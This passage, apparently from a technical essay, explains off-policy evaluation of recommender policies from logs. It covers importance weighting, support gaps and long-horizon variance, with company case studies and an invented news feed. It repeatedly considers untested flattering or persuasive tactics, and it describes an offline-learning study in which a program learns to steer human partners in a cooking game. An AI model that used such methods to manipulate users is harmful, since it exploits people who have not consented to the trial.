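Gilotte and colleagues consider a missed improvement much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary live test, while nobody will ever test the missed improvement. By that standard, their best estimator is useful as long as a live test follows. If Criteo had launched every policy that this estimator rated as an improvement, about 44 per cent of the launches would have made no detectable difference or made things worse. The estimator might look better on a wider range of policies, since a company probably doesn't run live tests of its worst ideas.

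Spotify had a smaller problem, with about 200 playlists to choose from. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) ran 12 policies live in the summer of 2018 and also scored them on logs from other policies. The reward was 1 if a listener who saw a playlist streamed a track from it for at least 30 seconds. The 12 policies form 66 pairs, and random guessing would order about 33 of them correctly.

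| Estimate | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, weights limited to 100 | 44 | 0.333 |
| IPS, weights limited to 1,000,000 | 47 | 0.424 |
| Self-normalised IPS, weights limited to 100,000 | 54 | 0.636 |
| IPS on a small, fully random log | 46 | 0.394 |

Only the self-normalised ranking was significantly better than chance. It had the two best policies at the top, though in reverse order. Both of the other estimates from the main log ranked first a policy that came fourth from the bottom in the live test. The self-normalised estimate was still far off on the size of the improvements. The best policy did 1.56 times as well as the baseline in the live test, but its estimate was 2.59 times the baseline.

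With importance weights clipped at 100, sampling errors were small enough that most pairs of policies differed significantly, but the estimates put a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The confidence intervals accounted for sampling error but not for the bias from clipping. Estimates from the fully random log used no clipping and so avoided this bias, but the log contained only 6,285 sessions because Spotify could show random pages to very few listeners without making the service worse. Those estimates ranked the sixth-best policy first and the best policy sixth.

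Gruson and colleagues identified the good setting by comparing several against the live results, which an operator hoping to avoid live tests wouldn't have. They recommend using logs to choose which policies to test live, and give the example of testing 200 ideas a week offline and then five of them live. A ranking that orders about four pairs in five correctly is valuable for that purpose.

A more recent comparison, at Amazon Music, had similar results. The service plays a sequence of songs based on one the customer requests, and Amazon wanted to include more new releases. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation of Content Blending in Station-Based Music Experiences*, Weaver, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) used self-normalised IPS to score policies that picked a new release with probability p, where one was available, and otherwise the song with the highest predicted listening time. They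 then tested five values of p on customers for 14 days.

The estimates ranked all five policies correctly but got the size of most changes wrong. At p = 0.25, the estimated number of new releases that customers played for at least 30 seconds rose by 732 per cent, and the measured number by 62 per cent. Estimated listening time fell by 1.63 per cent and measured listening time by 0.71 per cent. Weaver and colleagues point out that the estimates were averages per song and the live figures averages per customer. That does not obviously explain a twelvefold gap, because total listening time hardly changed, so customers can't have heard many fewer songs. The gap may arise because each sequence has only a few suitable new releases to draw on, which would run out as the customer listened. An estimator that scores each choice separately would not account for this.

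In a second live test, Weaver and colleagues compared the existing policy with four new ones, each tuned to keep plays of new releases about the same. The estimates ranked the four correctly by listening time, although one policy slightly increased listening time when a slight fall had been estimated. For plays of new releases, the estimated changes ranged from −2.4 to +4.6 per cent and the measured changes from −6.5 to +1.0 per cent, and two of the estimates had the wrong sign. The log contained few successful plays of new releases because the policy that produced it had not been promoting them.

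The social media company ShareChat had more success with discounted cumulative gain, a common score for ranked lists that adds up the rewards of the items and gives less weight to those further down, which fewer people see. In *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) derived a version that weights each logged reward by the exposure the item would get under the new policy, relative to the old one. It is unbiased under certain assumptions, including that the rankings a user sees in one session don't affect her responses in another. It correlated strongly with the live reward over time, even though some of the assumptions did not hold.

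A popular variant, nDCG, did not match the live tests. It divides each user's score by the highest score possible for that user, which can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose the highest possible scores are 10 for Ann and 1 for Bob. One policy scores 9 with Ann and 0.5 with Bob, and another scores 7 and 1. The first has a higher total, 9.5 against 8, but a lower normalised average, 0.70 against 0.85.

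### Accuracy on held-out data

Researchers often use nDCG for a different kind of offline test, which needs no propensities. They hide some of the items each user chose and check how high a recommender ranks them. This measures how well the recommender predicts past choices, but it can mislead because those choices depended on what the old system offered. In the invented news feed's log, 600 of the 1,160 clicks were on the calm report and 200 on the sensational story. A recommender that always shows the calm report would predict 52 per cent of the clicks, and one that always shows the sensational story only 17 per cent. In live use, the sensational story would get twice as many clicks as the calm report.

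Several of the best-known mismatches come from tests of held-out accuracy. *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations* (Beel, Genzmehr and colleagues, 2013) found that offline and live results for research-paper recommenders often contradicted each other. In *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* (2016), Stella, Rossetti and Zanker ran both kinds of test with the same participants, so differences between groups of people could not explain a mismatch. The offline accuracy ranking still clearly contradicted the live ranking. These results count against using held-out accuracy as a substitute for live tests, but they are not evidence about estimators that correct for which items the old system showed.

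Held-out accuracy sometimes does track live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a large live experiment at OTTO, a German online shop. The researchers used a single model to serve several groups of customers at once, each with a different balance between offline measures, to see which measures moved with the live results. Some aligned significantly with click rates, purchases after a click and units sold. A company could use this method to find out which offline measures are informative on its own site, but it would need to run a live experiment.

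The problem is worse for recommenders designed to plan ahead. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) surveyed papers on recommenders that learn to maximise reward over a sequence of interactions. Of the 24 relevant papers that tested them offline, 22 checked whether they could predict the next item a user chose. This test favours recommenders that imitate the one that produced the logs, and it ignores how a recommendation changes what the user does later, which is the main reason for planning ahead.

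### Unrecorded causes and estimated propensities

Even with full support and millions of rows, weighting can give the wrong answer if the propensities come from guesswork. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, illustrate this with two items. One has niche appeal: its fans always click on it and nobody else does. The other has general appeal, and everyone clicks on it with probability 0.7. The old policy can tell who is a fan and usually shows people the item that suits them. If 40 per cent of visitors are fans and the old policy picks the less suitable item 10 per cent of the time, a thousand visits look like this:

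| Visitors | Item shown | Propensity | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 fans | Niche | 0.9 | 360 | 360 |
| 400 fans | General | 0.1 | 40 | 28 |
| 600 others | Niche | 0.1 | 60 | 0 |
| 600 others | General | 0.9 | 540 | 378 |

A policy that always shows the niche item would get a click rate of 0.4, and one that always shows the general item would get 0.7. Now suppose the log records neither who is a fan nor the propensities. An analyst could estimate the propensities by counting how often each item appears, which gives 0.42 for the niche item and 0.58 for the general one. IPS then estimates the value of always showing the niche item as

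(360 / 0.42) / 1,000 ≈ 0.857,

and the value of always showing the general item as (406 / 0.58) / 1,000 = 0.7. The analyst would choose the niche item and lose more than two fifths of the clicks that the general item would have earned.

Being a fan is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded cause that affects both what people see and whether they click. A longer log would reduce the uncertainty around the estimate but leave it just as wrong. The standard check, that the weights should average 1, doesn't detect the error, because the 420 rows with the niche item each have a weight of 1/0.42 and the average over the thousand rows is exactly 1. Self-normalisation divides by this average, so it doesn't change the estimate. If the system had saved the true propensity with each row, the analyst would have got (360 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.4 without knowing who the fans were.

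Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared ordinary recommendations with randomly inserted ones in a short-video app, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos for both. On average, people watched 33.6 per cent of a video when the app's algorithm had chosen it and 13.3 per cent when it was chosen at random. About 73 per cent of the gap between the two logs' averages for each category came from differences in how long people watched the same videos, so the algorithm had evidently matched videos to viewers or moments that suited them. The ranking of the 38 categories changed less, with a correlation of 0.78 between the logs, and seven of the top ten stayed in the top ten. An analyst who treated the ordinary log as random would rank the categories roughly correctly but overestimate viewing by a factor of about two and a half.

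Estimated propensities can make estimates unreliable even when the log records the relevant context. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, constructed logs from five datasets to test policies that give something, such as a marketing offer, to the highest-scoring share of people. IPS failed in 6.3 per cent of the test settings with exact propensities and in 37 to 63 per cent with propensities estimated from the log, depending on the estimation method. The doubly robust estimator was hardly affected, because its reward model compensated for the errors in the propensities.

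The same benchmark examined effective sample size, which is commonly used as a warning sign. It is the number of equally weighted rows that would be as informative as the weighted log. In about 85 per cent of comparisons with exact propensities, the setting where IPS failed had a worse effective sample size than the one where it succeeded. With a poor model of the propensities, this figure fell to 5 per cent, so the setting where IPS failed almost always had the better effective sample size.

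Estimates can also be too high when an operator trains and scores a policy on the same log. The policy learns to favour actions that happened to do well in that log, and the same luck then raises its score. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* describes an extreme case in which a recommender trained and scored with the same weights looks optimal however badly it would perform. In the 2026 benchmark, scoring policies only on rows that were not used to train them reduced the bias by 58 to 92 per cent. The resulting estimate measures how well the training method works, which may differ from the value of the particular policy the operator wants to launch.

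### Short-term reward and lasting effects

The live tests in these comparisons counted clicks, streams, purchases and listening time, usually over a few days or weeks. Jeunen and Ustimenko also measured whether people kept using the service. They trained recommendation policies for a short-video platform to do well on log-based estimates, then tested two of them live for 14 days on 6.4 million and 14.8 million users. The reward the policies were trained to maximise rose by 0.04 to 0.27 per cent in one test and 0.14 to 0.32 per cent in the other. Neither test detected a change in retention, and the 95 per cent intervals ruled out changes larger than about 0.07 per cent in either direction.

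These comparisons are good evidence that log-based estimates can lead to policies with a higher short-term reward. They are much weaker evidence about lasting effects, since two weeks is a short time and people may keep using a service that is changing what they want. None of the company studies reports asking users about their preferences or beliefs before and after the test, so even perfect agreement between the log-based estimate and the live result would not show whether the policy changed them. At Yahoo, the policy's repetition of articles tired readers enough to matter, and the researchers removed this effect from the live figures before comparing them with the estimates.

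## Actions the log never contains

The policies in those live comparisons mostly rearranged things that the old systems already showed people. A company may also want to score a policy that does something new. Suppose the operator of the invented feed writes a fourth item, a short personal message that flatters the reader and links to a story. Half of the readers who got it would click. The logging policy never sent it. The new target policy would send it with probability 0.4 and show each of the three older items with probability 0.2, so its true value is

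0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.12 + 0.20) = 0.284.

That is more than twice the current policy's 0.116, but the log of 10,000 visits gives a different answer.

| Item | Rows | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report | 6,000 | 600 | 1/3 | 200 |
| Opinion piece | 3,000 | 360 | 2/3 | 240 |
| Sensational story | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Flattering message | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
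| Total | 10,000 | 1,160 | | 840 |

The IPS estimate is 0.084, so the operator would conclude that the new policy gets fewer clicks than the current one. The standard error does not account for the actions missing from the log. It is 0.0031, little more than a third of the standard error for the policy with 60 per cent sensational stories. A log of a million visits would reduce it to 0.0003, but the estimate would still be 0.084.

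### How each estimator fills the gap

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the exact size of this error. Let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in context x. IPS omits these actions from its sum, so its bias is

−Σₓ Pr(x) Σ π(a | x) μ(a, x), with the inner sum over the actions a in U(x).

The bias is minus the reward that the target policy would earn from unsupported actions, or −0.4 × 0.50 = −0.20 in the feed. The number of rows does not appear in the formula, so more data cannot reduce the bias. Clipping doesn't help either, because large weights are not the cause. If a policy sent the message to everyone, every logged row would have a weight of 0 and the estimate would be exactly 0, with no sampling error. Douglas and colleagues point out that this happens whenever a log holds only actions that the target policy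 would never take.

Leaving an action out of the sum amounts to assuming that its reward is zero. Whether that assumption is cautious depends on how the operator codes rewards. Suppose the operator subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the log records a click as 0 and a visit without a click as −1. The log holds the same information, but zero is now the best possible reward instead of the worst. IPS gives −0.516, equivalent to a click rate of 0.484, which makes the policy look far better than it is. Sachdeva and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their tests, where IPS chose much worse policies after they shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0.

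The other estimators also assign the message a click rate, though less obviously. Self-normalised IPS divides 0.084 by the average weight, 0.6, and gets 0.14, which would be correct if the message did as well as the older items do on average. The doubly robust estimator uses its model's prediction for the message, and its correction term cannot fix a bad prediction because the log contains no responses to the message. Correct propensities normally protect this estimator from a bad model, but they cannot do so here.

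| Method | Click rate it assumes for the message | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, click = 1 and no click = 0 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts the log's average | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.14 | 0.140 |
| IPS, click = 0 and no click = −1 | 1 | 0.484 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.284 |

The log does reveal how large the gap is. Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence between two policies as the probability that the target policy takes an action the logging policy never would:

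D(π | π₀) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σ π(a | x), again with the inner sum over U(x).

The support divergence and the expected average weight add up to 1, so the feed's average weight of 0.6 implies a divergence of 0.4. The average doesn't measure what the missing actions are worth.

Effective sample size, another common warning sign, is misleading here. The 10,000 rows are worth about 2,600 equally weighted ones for the policy with 60 per cent sensational stories, which the log can score correctly, but 6,000 for the policy with the flattering message, which it cannot. The measure is calculated only from the weights of rows in the log, and none of those rows contains the message.

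Missing actions can also ruin the choice between policies. Take any set of candidates that includes the logging policy, with rewards between r_min and r_max. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for some pattern of rewards, an analyst who picks the candidate with the highest IPS estimate can end up with one that falls short of the best by at least

(r_max − r_min) × (the largest support divergence of any candidate),

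even with unlimited data. Their proof imagines that every logged action earns the lowest reward and every missing action the highest. The log then gives the analyst no reason to leave the logging policy, although a better one is available.

The error can also favour a bad policy. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60 per cent of the time and each earns −1. These actions contribute −0.6 to its value, but IPS omits them and scores the policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. If the unsupported share were any larger, the bad policy could score higher than the good one, and one such policy among fifty candidates is enough to make the comparison unreliable.

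Logs often have gaps. A service with a large catalogue shows most people only a small part of it, and a chatbot rarely writes the same long reply twice. Many systems don't randomise and always show each user the item with the highest predicted reward. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranked lists fail drastically on such logs because of bias rather than variance.

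### Keeping the new policy close to the log

The crudest remedy is to forbid any action that the log lacks. If the target policy may not send the message and the message's probability is split equally among the older items, the policy's value is 0.14, which we can estimate from the log without bias. But this is the value of a different policy. Sachdeva and colleagues tested the ban on logs they built from a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card transactions, where they could check every answer. The ban did poorly, probably because the best actions were often forbidden, and it improved the least with extra data. It is also slow to run, because the new system has to work out what the old one might have done at every decision.

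The researchers had more success with a limit, κ, on the support divergence. With κ = 0.05, the feed could send the message in at most one visit in twenty. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the missing clicks could then shift the estimate by at most 0.05. The analyst enforces the limit by requiring the average weight to stay close to 1, which requires no model of rewards and no access to the old system beyond the logged propensities. This method did well on both datasets. When the researchers gave the reward models fewer features, the methods that relied on those models got much worse, but this method was unaffected.

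Limiting divergence controls exposure as well as error. If the message harmed everyone who received it, κ would cap the share of visits in which that happened. But someone still has to choose κ, and any value above zero lets the service try an untested tactic on users without calling it a trial.

When the application doesn't set a limit, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest choosing one by assuming that missing actions have about the same reward as the rarest logged ones. In the feed, the rarest logged item is the sensational story, with a click rate of 0.20. The estimate for the target policy would then be 0.084 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.164, still far below 0.284.

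Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, penalises weak support instead of setting a limit. The method is for recommenders that work in two stages, where one program draws up a shortlist and another picks from it. A new shortlisting program can put items in front of the second program that the old one always left out. CASP scores each candidate by its doubly robust estimate minus λ times its "support burden", which is the average squared weight:

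B(π) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x)² / π₀(a | x).

In the feed, the burden is 1 for the current policy, 1.12 for the milder change to proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 3.8 for the policy with 60 per cent sensational stories. With λ = 0.05, the setting in Chapagain's main tests, their scores are 0.066, 0.070 and −0.026, so CASP would choose the milder change. An action missing from the log makes the burden infinite. Chapagain replaces the action's zero probability with one in a billion, which gives the flattering policy a burden of about 160 million, large enough for the penalty to rule it out in practice.

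Chapagain tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, a research site, after reconstructing the recommendations that might have led to them. Selecting policies by estimated value alone produced ones that made roughly 65 per cent of their choices outside the log's support. Their estimated value averaged 0.888, against 0.831 for the policies CASP selected, which stayed almost entirely within the support. Effective sample size was again misleading, because it was higher for the unsupported policies (352) than for CASP's (213).

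Nobody knows whether the extra 0.057 was real, because the log that produced it was synthetic and most of the estimate came from a model. In simulations with known values, CASP's choices averaged 0.715, compared with 0.722 for the best competing method, so its caution reduced value only slightly. But CASP's guarantees assume that the log supports every candidate. The method cannot estimate what an untested tactic would do, though it can steer an operator away from one.

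### Predicting the response to a new action

An operator who wants to estimate the reward of an action missing from the log has to infer it from responses to other actions. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) describes each action by its features. A film's thumbnail, for instance, may show a man, a woman or a child, with a large or small title in one of three positions. A thumbnail can be new even though the log contains each of its features in other combinations. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward regardless of the others, the operator can work out these amounts from the log and add them up for the new thumbnail.

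Suppose the feed had logged three kinds of short notice. Plain notices had a click rate of 0.05, those that addressed the reader by name 0.10, and those that flattered readers in general 0.12. Adding the two increases to the plain rate predicts 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.17 for a notice that does both, which the log doesn't contain. But if flattery works mainly when it seems personal, the true rate could be 0.50.

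Kishimoto and colleagues relax the additive assumption by letting some features interact, but the log must then contain more combinations of those features. In experiments, their method chose good new actions where ordinary methods could not choose any. Their method would not help with the flattering message if the log had the names but no flattery, because every feature has to appear somewhere in the log.

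No statistical test can detect an interaction that had no chance to occur in the log. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proves this with a three-player game in which the first player always makes the same move in the log. In one version of the game, the first player's other move has an average payoff of 0.50. In another version, that move has a higher payoff when the second player joins in, and its average is 0.55. Both versions produce logs with the same distribution, so no test based on the log can tell them apart better than chance.

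Another approach is to put the new item in a category and use the category's average. In an ordinary log, that average depends on which items the old policy chose from the category. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary and random recommendations in a short-video app. After they removed the overall difference in viewing between the two logs, about half of the remaining gap between the category averages came from the mix of videos within each category. A new item may not resemble the mix that the old policy favoured.

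Sometimes another service, or the same service in another country, has already tried the action. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) combine logs from several such services or countries, which they call "domains". They group domains with similar average rewards, use weighting to estimate what the group has in common, and use a model to estimate what is specific to the domain of interest. The estimate is unbiased if the model correctly predicts how responses to each action differ between domains, but Natsubori and colleagues do not expect this condition to hold in practice.

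In a test on KuaiRec's table of users and videos, with 30 videos and ten artificial domains of 100 rows each, the method had the smallest error of those compared, even when up to 80 per cent of the videos were new to the domain of interest. The test favoured the method in one respect, because a given user responded to a given video in the same way in every domain, and only the mixture of users differed. Readers in two countries might react differently to the same flattery. The method also works only if people somewhere have already received the message, so it saves the operator a trial only because someone else has exposed people to the tactic.

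An action is easier to evaluate if the old policy took it for some people but not others. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) use logs from systems with no randomisation. If a shop sends coupons to everyone whose predicted response exceeds a threshold, customers just above and just below it are nearly alike, so comparing them shows the coupon's effect. Using data from Mercari, an online marketplace, they estimated that sending coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than it cost. To apply the result to customers far from the threshold, they assume that the coupon has the same effect on everyone. If nobody had received a coupon, there would be no threshold at which to compare customers.

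### Reporting a range

When the log lacks an action, an analyst can report every value consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey this problem across several sciences in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. They conclude that the data then determine only an upper and a lower bound, and that the distance between them depends on the assumptions the analyst adds.

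The weakest useful assumption, already used for clipped rows, is that a click rate lies between 0 and 1. This assumption puts the target policy's value between 0.084 and 0.084 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.484. The width of this interval, 0.4, is the support divergence times the range of possible rewards.

These bounds are too wide to show whether the target policy gets more clicks than the current one. The target policy gets more clicks if the message's click rate exceeds (0.116 − 0.084)/0.4 = 0.08. Every older item has a higher click rate than that, so the operator might reasonably expect more clicks, but would still know almost nothing about how strongly the message influences people.

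Bounds on the difference between two policies can be narrower. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, studies AI agents that choose among software tools, some of which the log lacks. For rewards between l and u, the width of the bounds on the difference between policies π and π′ is

(u − l) × Σₓ Pr(x) Σ |π(a | x) − π′(a | x)|, with the inner sum over U(x).

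If two candidate policies both send the flattering message 40 per cent of the time, its unknown effect cancels out of the comparison, and the log is enough to determine their average difference exactly. The difference between a candidate and the current policy, which never sends the message, could still be anything from −0.032 to 0.368.

Li used this result to build a cautious selector that departs from an existing policy only where the log contains both policies' choices. In five test runs with some tools missing from the log, the difference between the two policies was always identifiable, though neither policy's value was. If the existing policy already uses a harmful tactic, the selector keeps using it. Li also couldn't certify an improvement in any of the 15 runs on public data, because the intervals that allowed for sampling error were too wide.

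Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the bounds by assuming that similar people respond similarly to the same action. If d measures the distance between two people's recorded characteristics, their average responses may differ by at most L × d. Each person who could have received the action under the old policy then limits the possible response of a person who could not:

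μ̂(a, xⱼ) − L d(x, xⱼ) ≤ μ(a, x) ≤ μ̂(a, xⱼ) + L d(x, xⱼ).

Here μ̂(a, xⱼ) is the estimated response of person j to action a. For each person without coverage, the analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The analyst then averages each limit over these people and adds each average to an ordinary estimate for everyone else. Khan and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no amount of data could give tighter bounds.

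Suppose the feed had sent the message, but only to newer readers, those between 0 and 0.5 on a scale of how long people have used the site. If each of them clicked half the time and L is 1, a reader at 0.7 must click with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If L is 2, the range is 0.1 to 0.9. A larger L makes the assumption weaker and the bounds wider.

The researchers tried this on one hour of the Yahoo front-page data. They imagined a site that showed any article to readers who scored above 0.5 on one characteristic, and only the more promising articles to everyone else. They kept the rows that such a site would have logged, then evaluated policies with lower cut-offs, which would show the full range of articles to more readers. Because the articles in the original data were chosen at random, the researchers could use that data to check the results.

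With the cut-off at 0.25, the log lacked coverage for 16.8 per cent of the data points. A plain model fitted to the log overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5 per cent narrower than bounds that assumed only that the reward lay between 0 and 1. With the cut-off at 0.4, where 4.3 per cent of points lacked coverage, they were 91.5 per cent narrower. The bounds also widened as the plain model's error grew, so their width helped identify where its predictions were least reliable.

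Choosing L is difficult because the data can rule out values that are too small but cannot confirm any value. L is too small if the responses of two readers with coverage differ by more than it allows. Even if no such pair exists, responses may vary more sharply among readers without coverage. A short log may also miss such pairs. In another test, every sample of 1,000 rows was consistent with L = 2, but only about 11 per cent of 10,000-row samples were.

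Khan and colleagues therefore suggest asking how large L could be before the decision changed, rather than committing to one value in advance. In the Yahoo example, an operator who wanted a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent could accept the policy with a cut-off of 0.3 as long as L was no more than 0.5.

This method compares different people's responses to the same action. When nobody has received the action, there are no responses to compare, and the bounds for the flattering message return to 0.084 and 0.484.

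### Do similar tactics have similar effects?

To get narrower bounds for a wholly new action, an analyst has to assume that similar actions have similar effects. This assumption is often reasonable. Tomorrow's football report, for example, will probably do about as well as yesterday's with the same readers. An operator can test the assumption by hiding some past reports and predicting their click rates from the rest.

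The same check is less encouraging on the invented feed, where hiding the sensational story and averaging the click rates of the other two items would predict a rate of 0.11 for it, when its true rate is 0.20. Measures of similarity may also miss what makes a tactic effective. Many recommenders use embeddings, which represent each item as a list of numbers so that items with similar content or audiences lie close together. A message that flatters a reader and links to a calm report might lie close to that report because they share a subject. Using the report's click rate of 0.10 for the message would give an estimated policy value of 0.124.

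Bounds based on similarity can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the message is 0.3 away from the sensational story and the analyst assumes L = 0.5. The bounds are then 0.05 to 0.35 for the message's click rate and 0.104 to 0.224 for the policy's value. The policy's true value is 0.284, which is outside its range, but the analyst could not tell from the log that the assumption was wrong.

The likely direction of the error depends on why the action is missing. Sachdeva and colleagues note that operators tend to leave out actions that they expect to do badly. A model trained on the remaining actions will probably be too optimistic about the omitted ones, as the plain model was in the Yahoo test. A new persuasive tactic is missing for a different reason. Someone designed it, or an algorithm found it, because it seemed likely to do better than what the system already does. That expectation is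 evidence that it differs from the logged actions in how well it works.

Human trials show that estimating one tactic's effect from that of a similar tactic can produce large errors in either direction. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers making the same request. In the voter study, an estimate based on open conversations would have overstated the effect of covert remarks on the same issue about fivefold. The tactics in each comparison would have scored as similar on many measures.

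Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that offline data alone generally cannot remove the bias when many of the target policy's actions are missing. They propose trying only the missing actions on new people and using the log for the rest. In the feed, only the message's click rate is unknown. If 400 people received the message, the operator could combine their responses with the log and estimate the target policy's value with a standard error of about 0.010. A live run of the whole policy would need about 1,860 visits for the same precision, and about 740 of them would include the message. Using the log would therefore avoid a little under half of the exposures to the untested message, provided that the message doesn't change how people respond to the older items.

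## New tactics built from familiar steps

A log can contain every step of a tactic without containing the full sequence. For example, a chatbot may have often complimented users and often asked them for personal details, but never complimented a user for a week before asking. If the compliments change how people respond to the request, the logged reactions to each step won't show their combined effect.

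The same thing can happen in the invented feed. The target policy that shows sensational stories 60 per cent of the time uses only items that the log contains. But about 7.8 per cent of its readers would see five sensational stories in a row on their first five visits, against one in 100,000 under the logging policy. Suppose the site offers breaking-news alerts after the fifth visit. Five per cent of readers accept, except among those who have just seen five sensational stories in a row, half of whom accept. The acceptance rate under the target policy would be

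0.078 × 0.50 + 0.922 × 0.05 ≈ 0.085,

compared with 0.050 at present.

### The weight of a sequence

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, extended importance weighting to sequences of actions. The weight for a history of T visits is the product W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T, which is 7,776 for five sensational stories in a row. This formula requires no model of the user. The probability of a history depends on the policy's choices and the user's reactions, but a user with a given past reacts to a given item the same way under either policy, so the probabilities of those reactions cancel.

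The simplest estimator multiplies each history's total reward by W and averages the results. Precup and colleagues also proposed per-decision weighting, which uses the fact that a click on the second visit can't depend on what the feed shows on the fifth. It weights each reward only by the actions up to that point:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ (wᵢ₁ × … × wᵢₜ) rᵢₜ.

Suppose the operator wants to know how many clicks the target policy would get from each reader over five visits. At the usual click rates, it would get 5 × 0.164 = 0.82. With 10,000 histories, weighting by the whole sequence gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.37, and per-decision weighting reduces the error to 0.15. A live run with 10,000 readers would have a standard error of 0.008. Per-decision weighting doesn't help with the alerts, because readers accept or refuse them only after all five choices.

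Per-decision weighting can even increase variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step example in which it has about twice the variance of weighting by the whole sequence. The variance of each reward may fall, but errors at different steps that previously cancelled can add up.

### Support in principle and support in the data

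Unlike the flattering message, a run of five sensational stories can occur under the logging policy, and weighting by sequence is therefore unbiased. The support exists in principle, but a particular log may still contain no examples. The chance that 10,000 five-visit histories include none is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

In nine out of ten logs, the estimated acceptance rate for alerts averages 0.046, slightly below the current rate. In the rest, a single reader who accepted after five sensational stories adds 7,776/10,000, or 0.78, to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many logs because a few very large overestimates balance the many underestimates, but the operator has only one log.

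Checking the average weight would not help much. In a log with no runs of five sensational stories, the weights average about 0.92 instead of 1, but the average varies by about 0.14 between logs by chance. Collecting more data works, but the operator would need about 300,000 histories for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such run, and 10 million to expect a hundred.

Longer sequences are much harder to evaluate. The average squared weight of one visit in the feed is 3.8, and it is 3.8ᵀ for T visits because the weights multiply. The effective sample size is the number of histories divided by 3.8ᵀ.

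| Visits | Chance that all are sensational, logging policy | Same, target policy | Weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 2,632 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.078 | 7,776 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.006 | 60 million | less than 1 |

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that this pattern is general. If the two policies differ, then under mild conditions the variance of the whole-sequence estimator grows at least exponentially with length. The typical weight also shrinks towards zero, so nearly all the logged histories contribute almost nothing to the estimate. In 20 visits, the logging policy would typically show 12 calm reports, 6 opinion pieces and 2 sensational stories, and a history with that mix has a weight of about 0.000006.

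Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derived the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. If the future can depend on the whole past in any way, that error generally grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so a cleverer way of weighting sequences would not solve the problem. To do better, an analyst has to assume something about how the future depends on the past.

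### Steering people in a cooking game

A learning program can use a log to find new sequences of actions that nobody designed. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, as many times as they can. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. Every tactic in the game is therefore a sequence of these six actions.

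The researchers recorded 20 games between pairs of people, each 1,200 steps long. They recorded five more in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. They then gave the program two tasks that the recorded players had not had. One doubled the reward for soups delivered by the program's human partner, and the other doubled it for soups containing only tomatoes.

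To train the program, Hong and colleagues recalculated the rewards in the logged games under the new rules and used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed log. The algorithm works backwards from the logged rewards to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. In some games, a player noticed a plate nearby, picked it up and served the soup, so the algorithm gave a high value to situations with a plate near the partner. In other games, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. The algorithm therefore also gave a high value to putting a plate down near the partner. It lowered its estimates for actions that were not in the log, which made the program less likely to choose actions whose rewards it had overestimated.

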